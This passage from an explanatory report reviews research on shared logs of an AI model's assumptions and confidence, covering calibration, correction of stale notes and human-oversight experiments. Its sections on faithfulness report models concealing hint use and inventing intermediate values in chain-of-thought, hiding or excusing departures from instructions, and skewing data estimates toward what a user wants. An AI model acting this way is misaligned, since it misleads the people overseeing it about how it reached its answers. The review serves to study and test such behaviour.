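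| Model | Win rate without skills | Win rate with skills | Rating change, scientific cases | Rating change, other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 57% | −101 | −15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 73% | −11 | +24 |
| GLM-5.1 | 60% | 60% | −34 | +72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 38% | −54 | −34 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | 21% | +33 | +144 |
| Average of all 15 | 43% | 42% | −25 | +25 |

Kimi K2.5, the weakest model when tested without the skills, gained the most from them, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost the most. But in general, a model's strength doesn't predict how the skills affect its rating. Eight of the 15 overall ratings changed by less than ten points, and the average change was almost zero.

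The type of case mattered more. In the scientific cases, which asked for a single main hypothesis, 12 of the 15 models did worse with the skills. In the finance, computing and accident cases, which allowed any number of hypotheses, 11 did better. The subjects also differ in other ways, so the number of hypotheses may not be the cause. But that explanation would fit a fault Zhong and colleagues found in some of the models' working, where models sometimes developed several good ideas with the techniques and then left most of them out of the final answer. This is a reason to ask for the full table when asking an assistant to use ACH.

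A much smaller test of the older GPT-4 supports the same conclusion. Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026), in *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, gave it ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot, with 15 hypotheses in the answer key. GPT-4 identified nine relevant facts and three of the hypotheses when it followed set steps, and six facts and ten hypotheses when it worked on the whole problem at once.

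HypoArena can't show whether ACH itself helped, because the models chose and combined their own skills. It also measures how good a hypothesis looks, not whether it is true. The judging model's overall ranking closely matched that of human experts, but experts can also prefer a persuasive hypothesis that turns out to be wrong.

### A required field for counter-evidence

A system at Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which runs driverless trucks in mines and quarries, comes closer to a working log. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system investigates software failures. Several sessions of Claude Sonnet 5 examine the same vehicle recording with different methods. Each session writes its hypotheses on a form with fields for supporting evidence, counter-evidence, predictions and open questions. In the counter-evidence field, the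 model has to enter something that weakens its hypothesis or state that it found nothing.

An employee who reports a failure to the system often suggests a cause, and an early version tended to focus too narrowly on that cause. The new version gives the observed facts to every session but gives the suspected cause to only one, which must look for evidence both for and against it.

Seegers and colleagues tested the system on 12 past failures with known fixes, against a single session with the same model and tools.

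| Result | Full system | Single session |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty file among the top three hypotheses | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Faulty function among the top three hypotheses | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Typical cost per failure | $8.69 | $0.94 |

In one case, a truck had briefly exceeded a reduced speed limit and then stopped at the edge of a ramp. The employee blamed the speed control. The single session's three hypotheses all followed this theory and were all wrong. In the full system, a session that had never seen the theory found that the excess speed had switched off the search for dangerous ground. But the system gives more weight to hypotheses that several sessions reach independently, so it ranked this one only third.

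In another case, only the session that checked the employee's theory produced the correct explanation, so deleting the theory would have been a mistake. In a third case, looking for counter-evidence helped the model discover that restarting a truck had temporarily disabled a safety check. The model found this while disproving the employee's theory about where the truck had unloaded.

These examples are encouraging, but they don't show that the required field improved the results. The full system also had separate sessions, several methods and about eight times the budget. The gap of two cases in 12 could also be due to chance. A fair test would run the same system with and without the field.

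The study also shows that such work is hard to grade. Two Volvo engineers judged the full system's explanations against the known fixes. One accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine cases, and the other in only four. In three cases, the system identified a file or module that the real fix had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation. A log entry can likewise lead a team to the right problem while explaining it incorrectly.

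### Whether an entry describes what the model did

Anyone can check the MD5 entry by reading the program, but the analyst has no code to read that would show whether A2 affected a forecast of 60%. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* raises the question of how to verify that a model's work meets ODNI's Directive 203, but does not yet answer it.

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) tested what models assume about users by asking them for the three most likely descriptions of the user, or for scores from 0 to 1 on nine scales, such as whether the user wants emotional support. When people asked for advice about their relationships or behaviour, the models often described them as "seeking validation". This assumption could explain sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want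 to hear.

To test whether these statements were connected to the models' answers, the researchers identified patterns of internal activity in two of Meta's Llama models that went with high scores on each scale. They then strengthened or weakened those patterns while the model wrote. Strengthening the pattern for emotional support made the answers more flattering, and weakening it made them less so. The stated assumptions therefore corresponded to internal activity that can influence an answer.

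This doesn't make any single statement reliable. Cheng and colleagues warn that the patterns may reflect related features of the language instead of an assumption. Many of the scores also came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the experiment doesn't show that a Llama model can report its own assumptions accurately. The effects on factual answers were weak, and on one scale the effect was reversed, so strengthening the pattern for "the user wants objectivity" made the answers more evasive.

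Asking a model to state its assumptions first, by scoring the user on the nine scales, could also make its answers more sycophantic than if it replied directly. In a team's log, assumptions that the assistant writes before its forecast may likewise alter the forecast, but assumptions it writes afterwards can't have contributed to it and may be an invented justification.

In the best-known test of such justifications, researchers add a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question and check whether a model that follows the hint admits it in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one trigonometry problem, the hint gave the answer as 4, and a model worked backwards from it, making up an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach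 it. An assistant that has seen the analyst's forecast could fill in a log the same way, by choosing percentages that multiply to the forecast.

Both of those models date from early 2025, but later research has found similar problems without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models that answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" and justify each answer. It also reports cases where the reasoning leaves out important parts of the decision.

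Models hide departures from their instructions in different ways. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined their reasoning when they had to stay faithful to a source they might otherwise contradict. In 65% of cases, a Claude Sonnet model justified departing from the task, for example by calling the source misinformation. When GPT-4o departed from the source, its reasoning usually didn't mention it. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful, at 81%. A reviewer can question a written excuse, but one who hasn't seen the original instructions may mistake it for responsible judgment.

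*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research suggesting that written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. On easier questions, a model may settle on an answer early and keep writing. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that the final step from reasoning to answer was less faithful when the model was less sure of the answer, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. This is a problem for logs, because people need them most when the answer is uncertain.

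A team can test whether an assistant's forecast depends on a log entry without looking inside the model. It could open a new session, lower A2 from 80% to 55%, leave everything else unchanged and ask for a forecast. If the assistant uses the log as the earlier arithmetic suggests, its estimate should drop from about 58% to 49%. The team should repeat the test several times, because a model's answers vary, and try changing an entry that shouldn't matter. If that moves the forecast just as much, the assistant may be reacting to the fact that something changed.

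### How much a stated percentage means

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and told them to state how likely each answer was to be right. Some questions required careful arithmetic or the recall of an exact word from a book. Others were almost impossible, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

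The researchers scored the answers using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that assigns its answer a probability of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% will score 0.1875 on average.

| Who answered | Brier score |
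|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| Guessing and always saying 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Within each family, larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than Google's previous generation, mainly because it was often very confident and wrong.

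The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had given 82.7% as its confidence in every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall but would have scored a worse 0.143. Its actual score of 0.103 means that its confidence also helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, which helps a reader of a log decide which entry to check first.

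These results may not apply to the port log, because multiple-choice questions have known correct answers, whereas A2 is about a vote that hasn't happened. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reviews research which found that stated confidence varied widely with the prompt and tended to be too high. Seegers and colleagues avoided this problem at Volvo by having a separate model compare the hypotheses on qualities such as how well they fit the evidence, instead of using each session's stated confidence.

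The 80% beside A2 therefore means little until the team knows which model wrote it and how that model's past entries turned out. A log with dates and outcomes would let the team check, but they would need dozens of settled entries to tell a well-calibrated assistant from an overconfident one.

### When the user wants a particular answer

An assistant may infer from a log what the analyst hopes to find. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested how knowing this affects an assistant's data analysis. They invented price records for 50 hospitals, some of which had merged. By the end of the period they covered, the mergers had raised prices by 7 to 10% in three departments and not at all in three others, for an average increase of about 4.2%.

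Fourteen models analysed these data in response to three versions of a request. The neutral version asked whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The other two began with "I want to show" and gave a conclusion, either that hospitals raise prices or that they do not. Most models did each version 30 times, and the researchers repeated the test with the same numbers relabelled as sales in shops.

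The models that were most accurate after the neutral request tended to change their estimates most under pressure. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 reported much smaller price rises when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. Some models also changed their statistical methods. The shop data showed the same overall pattern.

One objection is that "I want to show" sounds like an instruction to argue a case. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful assistant may present its findings favourably, but its estimate should stay the same. A more serious limit is that 14 models are too few to establish a general trade-off between accuracy and stability. Stability also isn't enough on its own, since a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would be perfectly stable.

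The study doesn't show how much pressure a log creates. A row that reads "held at 90%" is a milder signal than a request to prove a point, and newer versions of these models have since been released. But a team can easily repeat the test with its own assistant. It can use the same log in three new sessions, asking what the evidence supports in the first, for the case for reopening in the second, and for the case against in the third. If the estimated probability changes with the request, the team shouldn't treat any of the three answers as an independent opinion.

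### Entries that should have lost their influence

When the team corrects an entry in the log, the assistant also has to stop relying on the old version. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, found that models are bad at this. In their opening example, a user wants help with a memo for tomorrow's review, and the assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that engineers will use the memo to work out why a launch failed. The assistant adds the technical causes, but the memo still sounds as if it were meant to impress a board.

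The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same information in different orders. When the unclear request came before the explanation rather than after it, Pro's success rate fell from 50% to 43% and Flash's from 55% to 46%. Traces of the model's earlier assumption were most common in computer code, where an early mistake can shape the whole structure. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the answers, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

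Lin and colleagues warn that a written record can make this worse. A summary or ledger that turns an open question into a settled statement gives the model another anchor. They want assistants to track whether each assumption is tentative, confirmed, unresolved or invalidated. The port log has no column for this status, and a percentage can't replace it, because an assumption can be rated 80% both before and after someone has checked the source.

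Explicitly telling the model to drop its earlier interpretation reduced the traces. In a small trial, having the model resolve the uncertainty before writing anything removed them completely. This suggests that when A2 fails, the port team would be safer giving a clean log to a new session than correcting the assistant mid-conversation.

Models can also keep relying on their own notes after the notes are out of date. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) tested AI agents that kept notes on patients' records while the records changed. Some of the agents kept using an old value, and in the tests with the larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the new value was in the model's input every time this happened. Using the notes also took more text than rereading the source. For a short source, such as a union's ballot results, the assistant may do better to reread the original than to rely on its log entry.

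A related weakness is that models respond too little when the facts no longer fit the explanation they have been using. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) measured how strongly 14 models responded to three observations that broke the existing pattern. The models scored between 0.09 and 0.43, while an ideal reasoner that had given a better explanation even a 0.5% chance at the start would have scored above 0.80. If the crane drivers walk out, an assistant may likewise lower its forecast a little without adding the new entry that the log needs.

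Training can help a model catch errors in its notes. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) gives an example in which researchers replaced a true item in a model's memory notes with a plausible false one. The original model copied the false item into its answer. A version trained to be selective in using such notes looked in the archive, found the error and corrected it. When the notes were reliable, both versions answered correctly without extra checks. A team can test its own assistant the same way by putting a false ballot result in a copy of the log, giving the assistant access to the real results and seeing whether it looks them up.

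## Experiments that show people an AI's assumptions or uncertainty

No published trial appears to have compared the accuracy of analysts' joint judgments with AI when they did and didn't have a shared log. The closest may be *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), which gave some people a scaffold for their work with an AI assistant, in versions called "AI-Prefilled" and "Co-Evolving". It mainly measured what people asked the assistant to do, such as interpret or compare the facts of a case. It also rated how well they prepared, which doesn't show whether their conclusions were correct.

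The lack of evaluation extends beyond logs to human oversight more broadly. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI tools for investigators who work from public sources, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of using them responsibly. The review lists as an open question when human reviewers catch an AI's errors and when they merely approve them.

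The closest evidence comes from experiments that show people one part of a log's contents, such as a confidence figure, an assumption they can edit or the evidence for a claim. These experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Suppose entry A2 in the port log is the assumption that union members will approve the deal, and it is wrong. Felt control is whether the analyst feels able to correct the entry. Agreement is whether the analyst accepts it. Verification is whether the analyst looks up how the union has voted before. Accuracy is whether the final forecast is closer to the truth.

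### Confidence in each step of an answer

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine. People read an AI's answer to each question before giving their own. Four of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong. Before answering, people could open the links in the AI's answer or search the web on the same page.

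The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays. The first showed only the answer, and the second added one percentage for the AI's uncertainty about the whole answer. The third was a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth shaded individual words red, darker where the AI was less certain.

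| Outcome | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73%* |
| Clicked a link | 56% | No clear change | 32%* | No clear change |
| Searched the web | 34% | No clear change | 25%* | No clear change |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

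(An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the first display.)

The step-by-step diagram is the closest of these to a log. It resembles the port forecast with its assumptions set out around it, although it had no column for sources and users couldn't edit it. People who saw it checked less and felt less sure of their own answers, but they were about as accurate as people who saw no uncertainty.

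The diagram didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones either. People who saw it accepted the AI's answer 82% of the time when it was right and 52% when it was wrong, compared with 83% and 52% for people who weren't shown any uncertainty. Shading individual words raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking. Twelve people who saw it did no checking, compared with five who saw one percentage and four who saw shaded words. Some who didn't check said they trusted the AI or that its answer already covered the key information. A tidy log could reassure an analyst in the same way.

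The size of the fall in link clicks is uncertain. In a separate breakdown, the click rate in the diagram group was 12% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong, which can't average 32%. The fall itself is easier to believe, because web searches also fell and more people in this group said they had relied on the AI's answer.

With 384 answers per group, the experiment could detect a change in accuracy of about seven percentage points but could easily miss one of three or four. It therefore rules out a large benefit on these questions, but not a small one.

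The result might have been better with a better model. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, and the researchers deliberately didn't correct its estimates for overconfidence. If the percentages differ little between right and wrong answers, people can't use them to find the errors. The best models in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test gave more informative figures. The three displays also used different calculations of uncertainty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more detail from the effect of different numbers or a different picture.

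The participants were also laypeople, and the researchers excluded anyone with a medical job. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right, no better than guessing. An analyst who knows labour disputes would probably learn more from looking up a union's past votes.

### Evidence on the same page

People may check more if they don't have to leave the page to do it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Everyone saw the verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened the documents behind the verdict. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read what had made the AI more or less certain, and a third group had no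 real explanation.

Nearly two-thirds of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In the earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, where the evidence was behind a link to another website, 10 to 28% of people clicked it. The tasks differed, so the layout may not explain the whole difference, but the result is a good reason to paste the relevant passage into a log's "basis" column rather than just linking to it.

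Explanations reduced this checking. Of the people who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who read an explanation of the AI's verdict and 55% of those who read an explanation of its certainty. The three groups used the AI's verdict about equally often (54%, 58% and 52%). As with the step-by-step diagram, people read the AI's reasoning in place of some of the evidence, and their agreement with the AI didn't clearly change.

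People distinguished between good and bad verdicts, using 73% of the correct ones and 36% of the incorrect ones. Every group could open the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence contributed to this.

The study also did not measure accuracy. In an early version, the researchers asked test participants whether each claim was true or false, but people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the choice to "use AI prediction" or "do more research". Someone who always chose more research would never accept a wrong verdict, but would also never reach a conclusion.

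The researchers also left out source names, and some people then took statistics in a document as a sign that it was reliable. This matters for a log because an assistant can easily add a figure to an entry. "Members approved 17 of the last 20 deals" looks better supported than "members usually approve deals", but if neither gives a source, both need the same check.

A cited source can reassure people who never open it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources, although they opened a source only 22 to 28% of the time. The researchers had made sure those sources were good. A team can't assume this about the sources an assistant cites in a log, so someone has to open them.

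### Assumptions that people can edit

An analyst who finds a mistake still has to get the assistant to use the correction. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues ran an early test of assumptions that people can edit directly. They first watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. Of the 301 requests people typed, 36 corrected one of the AI's assumptions. As the conversations grew longer, people often lost track of which assumptions still applied.

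The researchers then built three interfaces on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The first worked like an ordinary chat and listed the AI's assumptions, but people could change them only by typing another request. The second divided the analysis into steps and let people edit the assumptions before the AI wrote the code for each step. The third showed editable assumptions for the whole task, followed by an editable plan and then the code.

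Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python each did two tasks with each of the three interfaces. The researchers had chosen and altered the tasks so that the AI always failed without help. In one task, people had to find the five highest-rated Nivea products in a shop's data, but the AI overlooked some of Nivea's sub-brands and didn't clean up the ratings. If someone said they had finished but an error remained, the experimenter gave them a hint.

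| Result | Ordinary chat | Editable, step by step | Editable, whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks not completed, out of 36 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Hints needed | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Average time per task | 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |

People felt significantly more in control with both editable interfaces, and found it easier to verify and correct the AI's work. But there was no clear evidence that the interfaces improved the work, because the differences in hints and time could easily be due to chance, and too few people failed a task to compare the failures statistically.

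Because the hints helped almost everyone finish, a difference in task success was hard to find. The number of hints is more informative, since it shows how often people thought they were done when they weren't. People got the fewest hints with the step-by-step interface, and a trial with several times as many people could show whether that was due to chance.

This experiment can't show what people gain from seeing an AI's assumptions, because the ordinary chat displayed them too. It can't fully isolate the effect of editing them either, since the two new interfaces also let people edit the code and ask questions about the data without interrupting the main task. Participants asked 82 such questions, mostly to understand the data and its limits, and this may explain much of why verification felt easier.

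Still, one participant said that when the assumptions were fixed, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". If being able to change an entry makes people more willing to question it, a log should let analysts edit the assistant's entries directly, not only comment on them in a chat.

People can also feel in control when they are not. In the editable interfaces, changing an early assumption erased any edits further down, and the model sometimes ignored a change. Kazemitabaar and colleagues recommend that later studies measure actual control. The earlier test of changing A2 and asking for a new forecast would measure this for a shared log.

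Some later systems have adopted parts of this design. Wu's AssumptionMiner, for example, limits each edit to the linked lines of code, which would avoid wiping out unrelated work, but Wu didn't test whether it helped people make better decisions. Other researchers have worked on the problem that an AI's answer may contain far more doubtful claims than anyone has time to check.

### Choosing what to check

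*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that ranks the claims in a long AI answer by how much they need checking. For each claim, the system explains what might be wrong and suggests a way to check. It can also flag two statements that conflict. It works much like a log that an assistant has sorted with the most doubtful entries first.

Eighteen regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26, prepared AI-written texts for a teammate. They could make only five checks per text. Each person used U-Lens for one text and a simpler display for another. The simpler display labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

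| Result | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on claims with no error, out of five | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Average time for the whole task | 22 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Checked claims that people judged correctly | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 3.59 | 2.75 |

U-Lens clearly helped people choose what to check and save time, and it improved their notes. The gain in correct judgments could be due to chance. Both displays included information about uncertainty, so the study doesn't show how either compares with an answer without it.

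People using U-Lens mostly checked claims that contained errors, but they often couldn't confirm what was wrong. By the researchers' count, about 97% of the claims they checked contained an error, so marking every one as wrong would have scored much higher than the 72.5% that people achieved.

The accuracy score covers only the claims people chose to check, so it doesn't count errors they left in the rest of the text. Several participants worried about this. One admitted reading the unmarked passages less carefully, and another said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". In the port log, a ranking could lead the analyst straight to A2 but wouldn't reveal that the crane drivers belong to a different union.

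Participants found the work less demanding and felt better supported at every stage, but they had mixed feelings about control, and some felt that the system had done part of their thinking for them. However, participants followed its main suggestion for how to check a claim in only 43 of 90 cases.

### Warnings and highlighted doubts

A log might also protect people by making them more cautious about everything the assistant writes. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people to test three ways of doing this. People answered two hard reasoning questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice equally common.

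One group saw the plain advice, a second saw it with a reminder to verify the information, a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth saw reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it. The table covers the reasoning questions, in cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. "Good advice" means advice that would have made the answer correct.

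| Form of advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

All three changes made people less likely to follow bad advice, although the result for the reminder was on the edge of statistical significance. Highlighting doubts and withholding the answer also seemed to make people less likely to follow good advice, but those differences could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following good advice and rejecting bad advice, but not on the task with the jars. None of the changes made people's final answers significantly more accurate on either task.

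The reasoning questions help explain how overreliance can fall without a gain in accuracy. Before seeing any advice, people answered only 36% of them correctly. People who rejected bad advice therefore often still gave a wrong answer, and those who rejected good advice always did.

Taken at face value, the table shows that highlighting stopped people from following 18 of every 100 pieces of bad advice and 14 of every 100 pieces of good advice. If about four in ten of the people who saw bad advice had been right at first, highlighting saved about seven correct answers per 100 pieces of bad advice and lost 14 per 100 pieces of good advice. This estimate is rough, but it shows why a team shouldn't judge a log by how often people reject the assistant's entries.

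Across all the reasoning questions, people's confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they chose correctly. An analyst who feels surer of A2 after reading the assistant's reasons may therefore be no more likely to be right about it.

Participants were reminded to verify the advice, but Bo and colleagues asked them not to consult outside sources, so they could verify it only by thinking harder. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about how people check advice against other sources. Participants also had to answer once on their own before seeing any advice, which may itself make them more careful.

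The reminder's benefit may not last or apply elsewhere. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a study in which a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no effect on whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. The paper finds it more promising to tell people where a particular AI tends to fail, which helped them spot errors in three kinds of task. A log could do this with a note beside the assistant's entries, such as "four of this assistant's last ten claims about past votes were wrong".

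Extra analysis may have no effect. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people used an AI's predictions to judge someone's income or whether an offender would reoffend. Adding analysis written by a language model didn't significantly change their accuracy or how often they wrongly accepted or rejected the predictions. This was true whether they saw the analysis all at once or in stages.

### Why the outcomes come apart

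The table compares the five main experiments. "No clear change" means that any difference could be due to chance.

| Study and comparison | Felt control | Agreement with the AI | Verification | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villavicencio and colleagues: uncertainty for each step, against none | Not measured | No clear change | Fewer link clicks and web searches | No clear change |
| Warren and colleagues: explanations, against none | Not measured | No clear change | Fewer people opened all the evidence | Not measured |
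| Kazemitabaar and colleagues: editable assumptions, against fixed ones | Higher | Not measured | Felt easier | No clear change in task success |
| Mei and colleagues: ranked doubts, against sentence labels | Felt better supported, but some felt less independent | Not measured | Faster and better aimed | No clear change |
| Bo and colleagues: warnings and similar changes, against plain advice | Not measured | Less agreement with bad advice, and sometimes with good advice | Not allowed | No clear change |

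None of the four experiments that measured accuracy found a clear improvement in it, although three found an improvement in something else. Two had only 18 participants, so they could have missed a useful gain. A more basic reason that a display can help with one outcome and not another is that most displays help with only one step in correcting an error. A person has to suspect the error, check it and understand what the check shows.

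An example with invented figures shows how a log could make people more suspicious without making them more accurate. Suppose A2 is wrong. Without a log, the analyst has a 30% chance of suspecting it, a 60% chance of then looking up past votes, and a 70% chance of drawing the right conclusion from them. The chance of correcting the error is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 13%. If a log raises the chance of suspicion to 50%, the chance of correction rises to 21%. But if the log's neat reasons also reduce the chance of checking from 60% to 35%, roughly the same proportional fall as in link clicks with the step-by-step diagram, the chance of correction drops back to about 12%.

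The benefit also depends on whether people can judge the doubtful claims correctly. With U-Lens, people found the doubtful claims but misjudged more than a quarter of them. In the medical experiment, people could search the web and still got about a third of the answers wrong. A log that shows analysts what to check will help most when they have the knowledge and sources to check it.

Felt control is less closely related to accuracy than the other outcomes are, because it depends on whether people can change an entry, not on whether they know what the entry should be. Agreement with the AI is hard to interpret unless we know whether the AI was right. If an analyst accepts five more correct entries and five fewer wrong ones, total agreement stays the same even though the analyst's judgment has improved.

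Researchers often measure whether people rely on an AI without measuring whether they doubt or check its output. Blanchard and colleagues classify 18 studies by whether they examine people's scepticism, verification or reliance. All 18 cover reliance, but only six cover verification and two cover scepticism. When a study that measures only reliance finds no effect, readers may be unable to tell whether people never noticed the problem, noticed it but didn't check, or checked and learned nothing. Blanchard and colleagues also warn against judging an AI tool by its users' satisfaction or confidence, since people can be happier with a tool that leads them to worse decisions.

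All five experiments lasted at most a few hours, and no participant had to deal with the consequences of a bad entry. An analyst who owns A2 for three weeks has more time and more reason to check it, but also more time to get used to seeing 80% beside it. A trial of a real log would need to follow people long enough to find out which effect matters more.

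## Experiments on who judges first

If an analyst sees the assistant's 80% beside A2 in the port log and then answers 70%, nobody can tell what the analyst would have answered without seeing it. Researchers avoid this problem by controlling who judges first.

### Two ways to measure the pull

In the first design, people judge alone, see the AI's output and judge again. Their movement gives the anchoring weight directly, and researchers call it the weight of advice:

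weight = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

The formula gives 0.6 in the earlier example, where the analyst moved from 55% to 70% after seeing the assistant's 80%. It is undefined when the person's first answer equals the assistant's. The result is below 0 if people move away from the advice and above 1 if they move past it.

Researchers can't measure how far a yes-or-no answer moves toward the advice, so they count switches. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance in this design as starting with the right answer, seeing wrong advice and switching to it. If the first answer matches the advice, researchers can't tell whether the advice had any effect. The method therefore misses cases where the analyst and the assistant start with the same mistake, and a shared log could make those cases more common.

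In the second design, people see the output before they judge. There is no first answer to compare with, so researchers show different values to randomly chosen groups. If analysts who see 80% answer 70% on average, and those who see 40% answer 50%, a 40-point difference in the output has moved the answers by 20 points, a pull of 0.5. Researchers can also give every group the same material and vary its order. This design is closer to opening a log that someone else has filled in, but it gives only an average for each group. The first design measures the pull on each person, but having to think before seeing the output may weaken that pull.

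### Pathologists and an AI's estimate

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Experts usually estimate it by eye and often disagree.

Each expert assessed 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had only ten seconds for half the images. The AI was a working image-recognition system that did very well on about half the images and made large errors on many of the others.

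The researchers then calculated how much weight each estimate had in the experts' final answers. The experts' own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Time pressure brought the two weights closer together.

| Result | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
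| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The AI reduced the average error but didn't improve every kind of decision. One common genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 assessments, an expert who had been right without the AI made the same mistake as the AI when using it. The AI corrected an expert's mistake in only 29.

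Experts adjusted their estimates towards the AI's whether the AI's estimate was better or worse than their own first one. They adjusted less when it was worse, so they could partly tell good advice from bad.

The two-week gap makes the exact weights uncertain. Looking at each image afresh would have changed some of the experts' answers even without AI. Good second estimates would also agree with good AI estimates to some extent even if the experts had ignored the AI, because both follow the true percentage. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the 0.44 came from the advice.

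Rosbach and colleagues also report a second measure, which averaged 0.51, but it doesn't account for the direction of movement. An expert who first said 40%, saw the AI's 60% and then said 30% would score 0.25 despite moving away from the AI's answer.

### When a weight of about half makes sense

When advice is independent and as accurate as a person's own estimate, the best weight to give it is one half. Research that Rosbach and colleagues cite found that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice. A weight of 0.44 is therefore not a mistake in itself, and the fall in average error suggests that the experts gained from it.

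However, the best weight differs from image to image. Suppose an expert's typical error is 14 points, the AI's is 5 points on easy images and 28 on hard ones, and their errors are unrelated. The best weight on the AI is 0.89 for easy images and 0.2 for hard ones. An expert who always used 0.44 would trust the AI too little on easy images and too much on hard ones.

A number on a screen gives people few clues about which kind of image they are looking at. A log's "basis" column gives more, but that helps only if people adjust how much weight they give the number. The pathology study suggests they don't adjust it enough.

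### Summaries before and after the evidence

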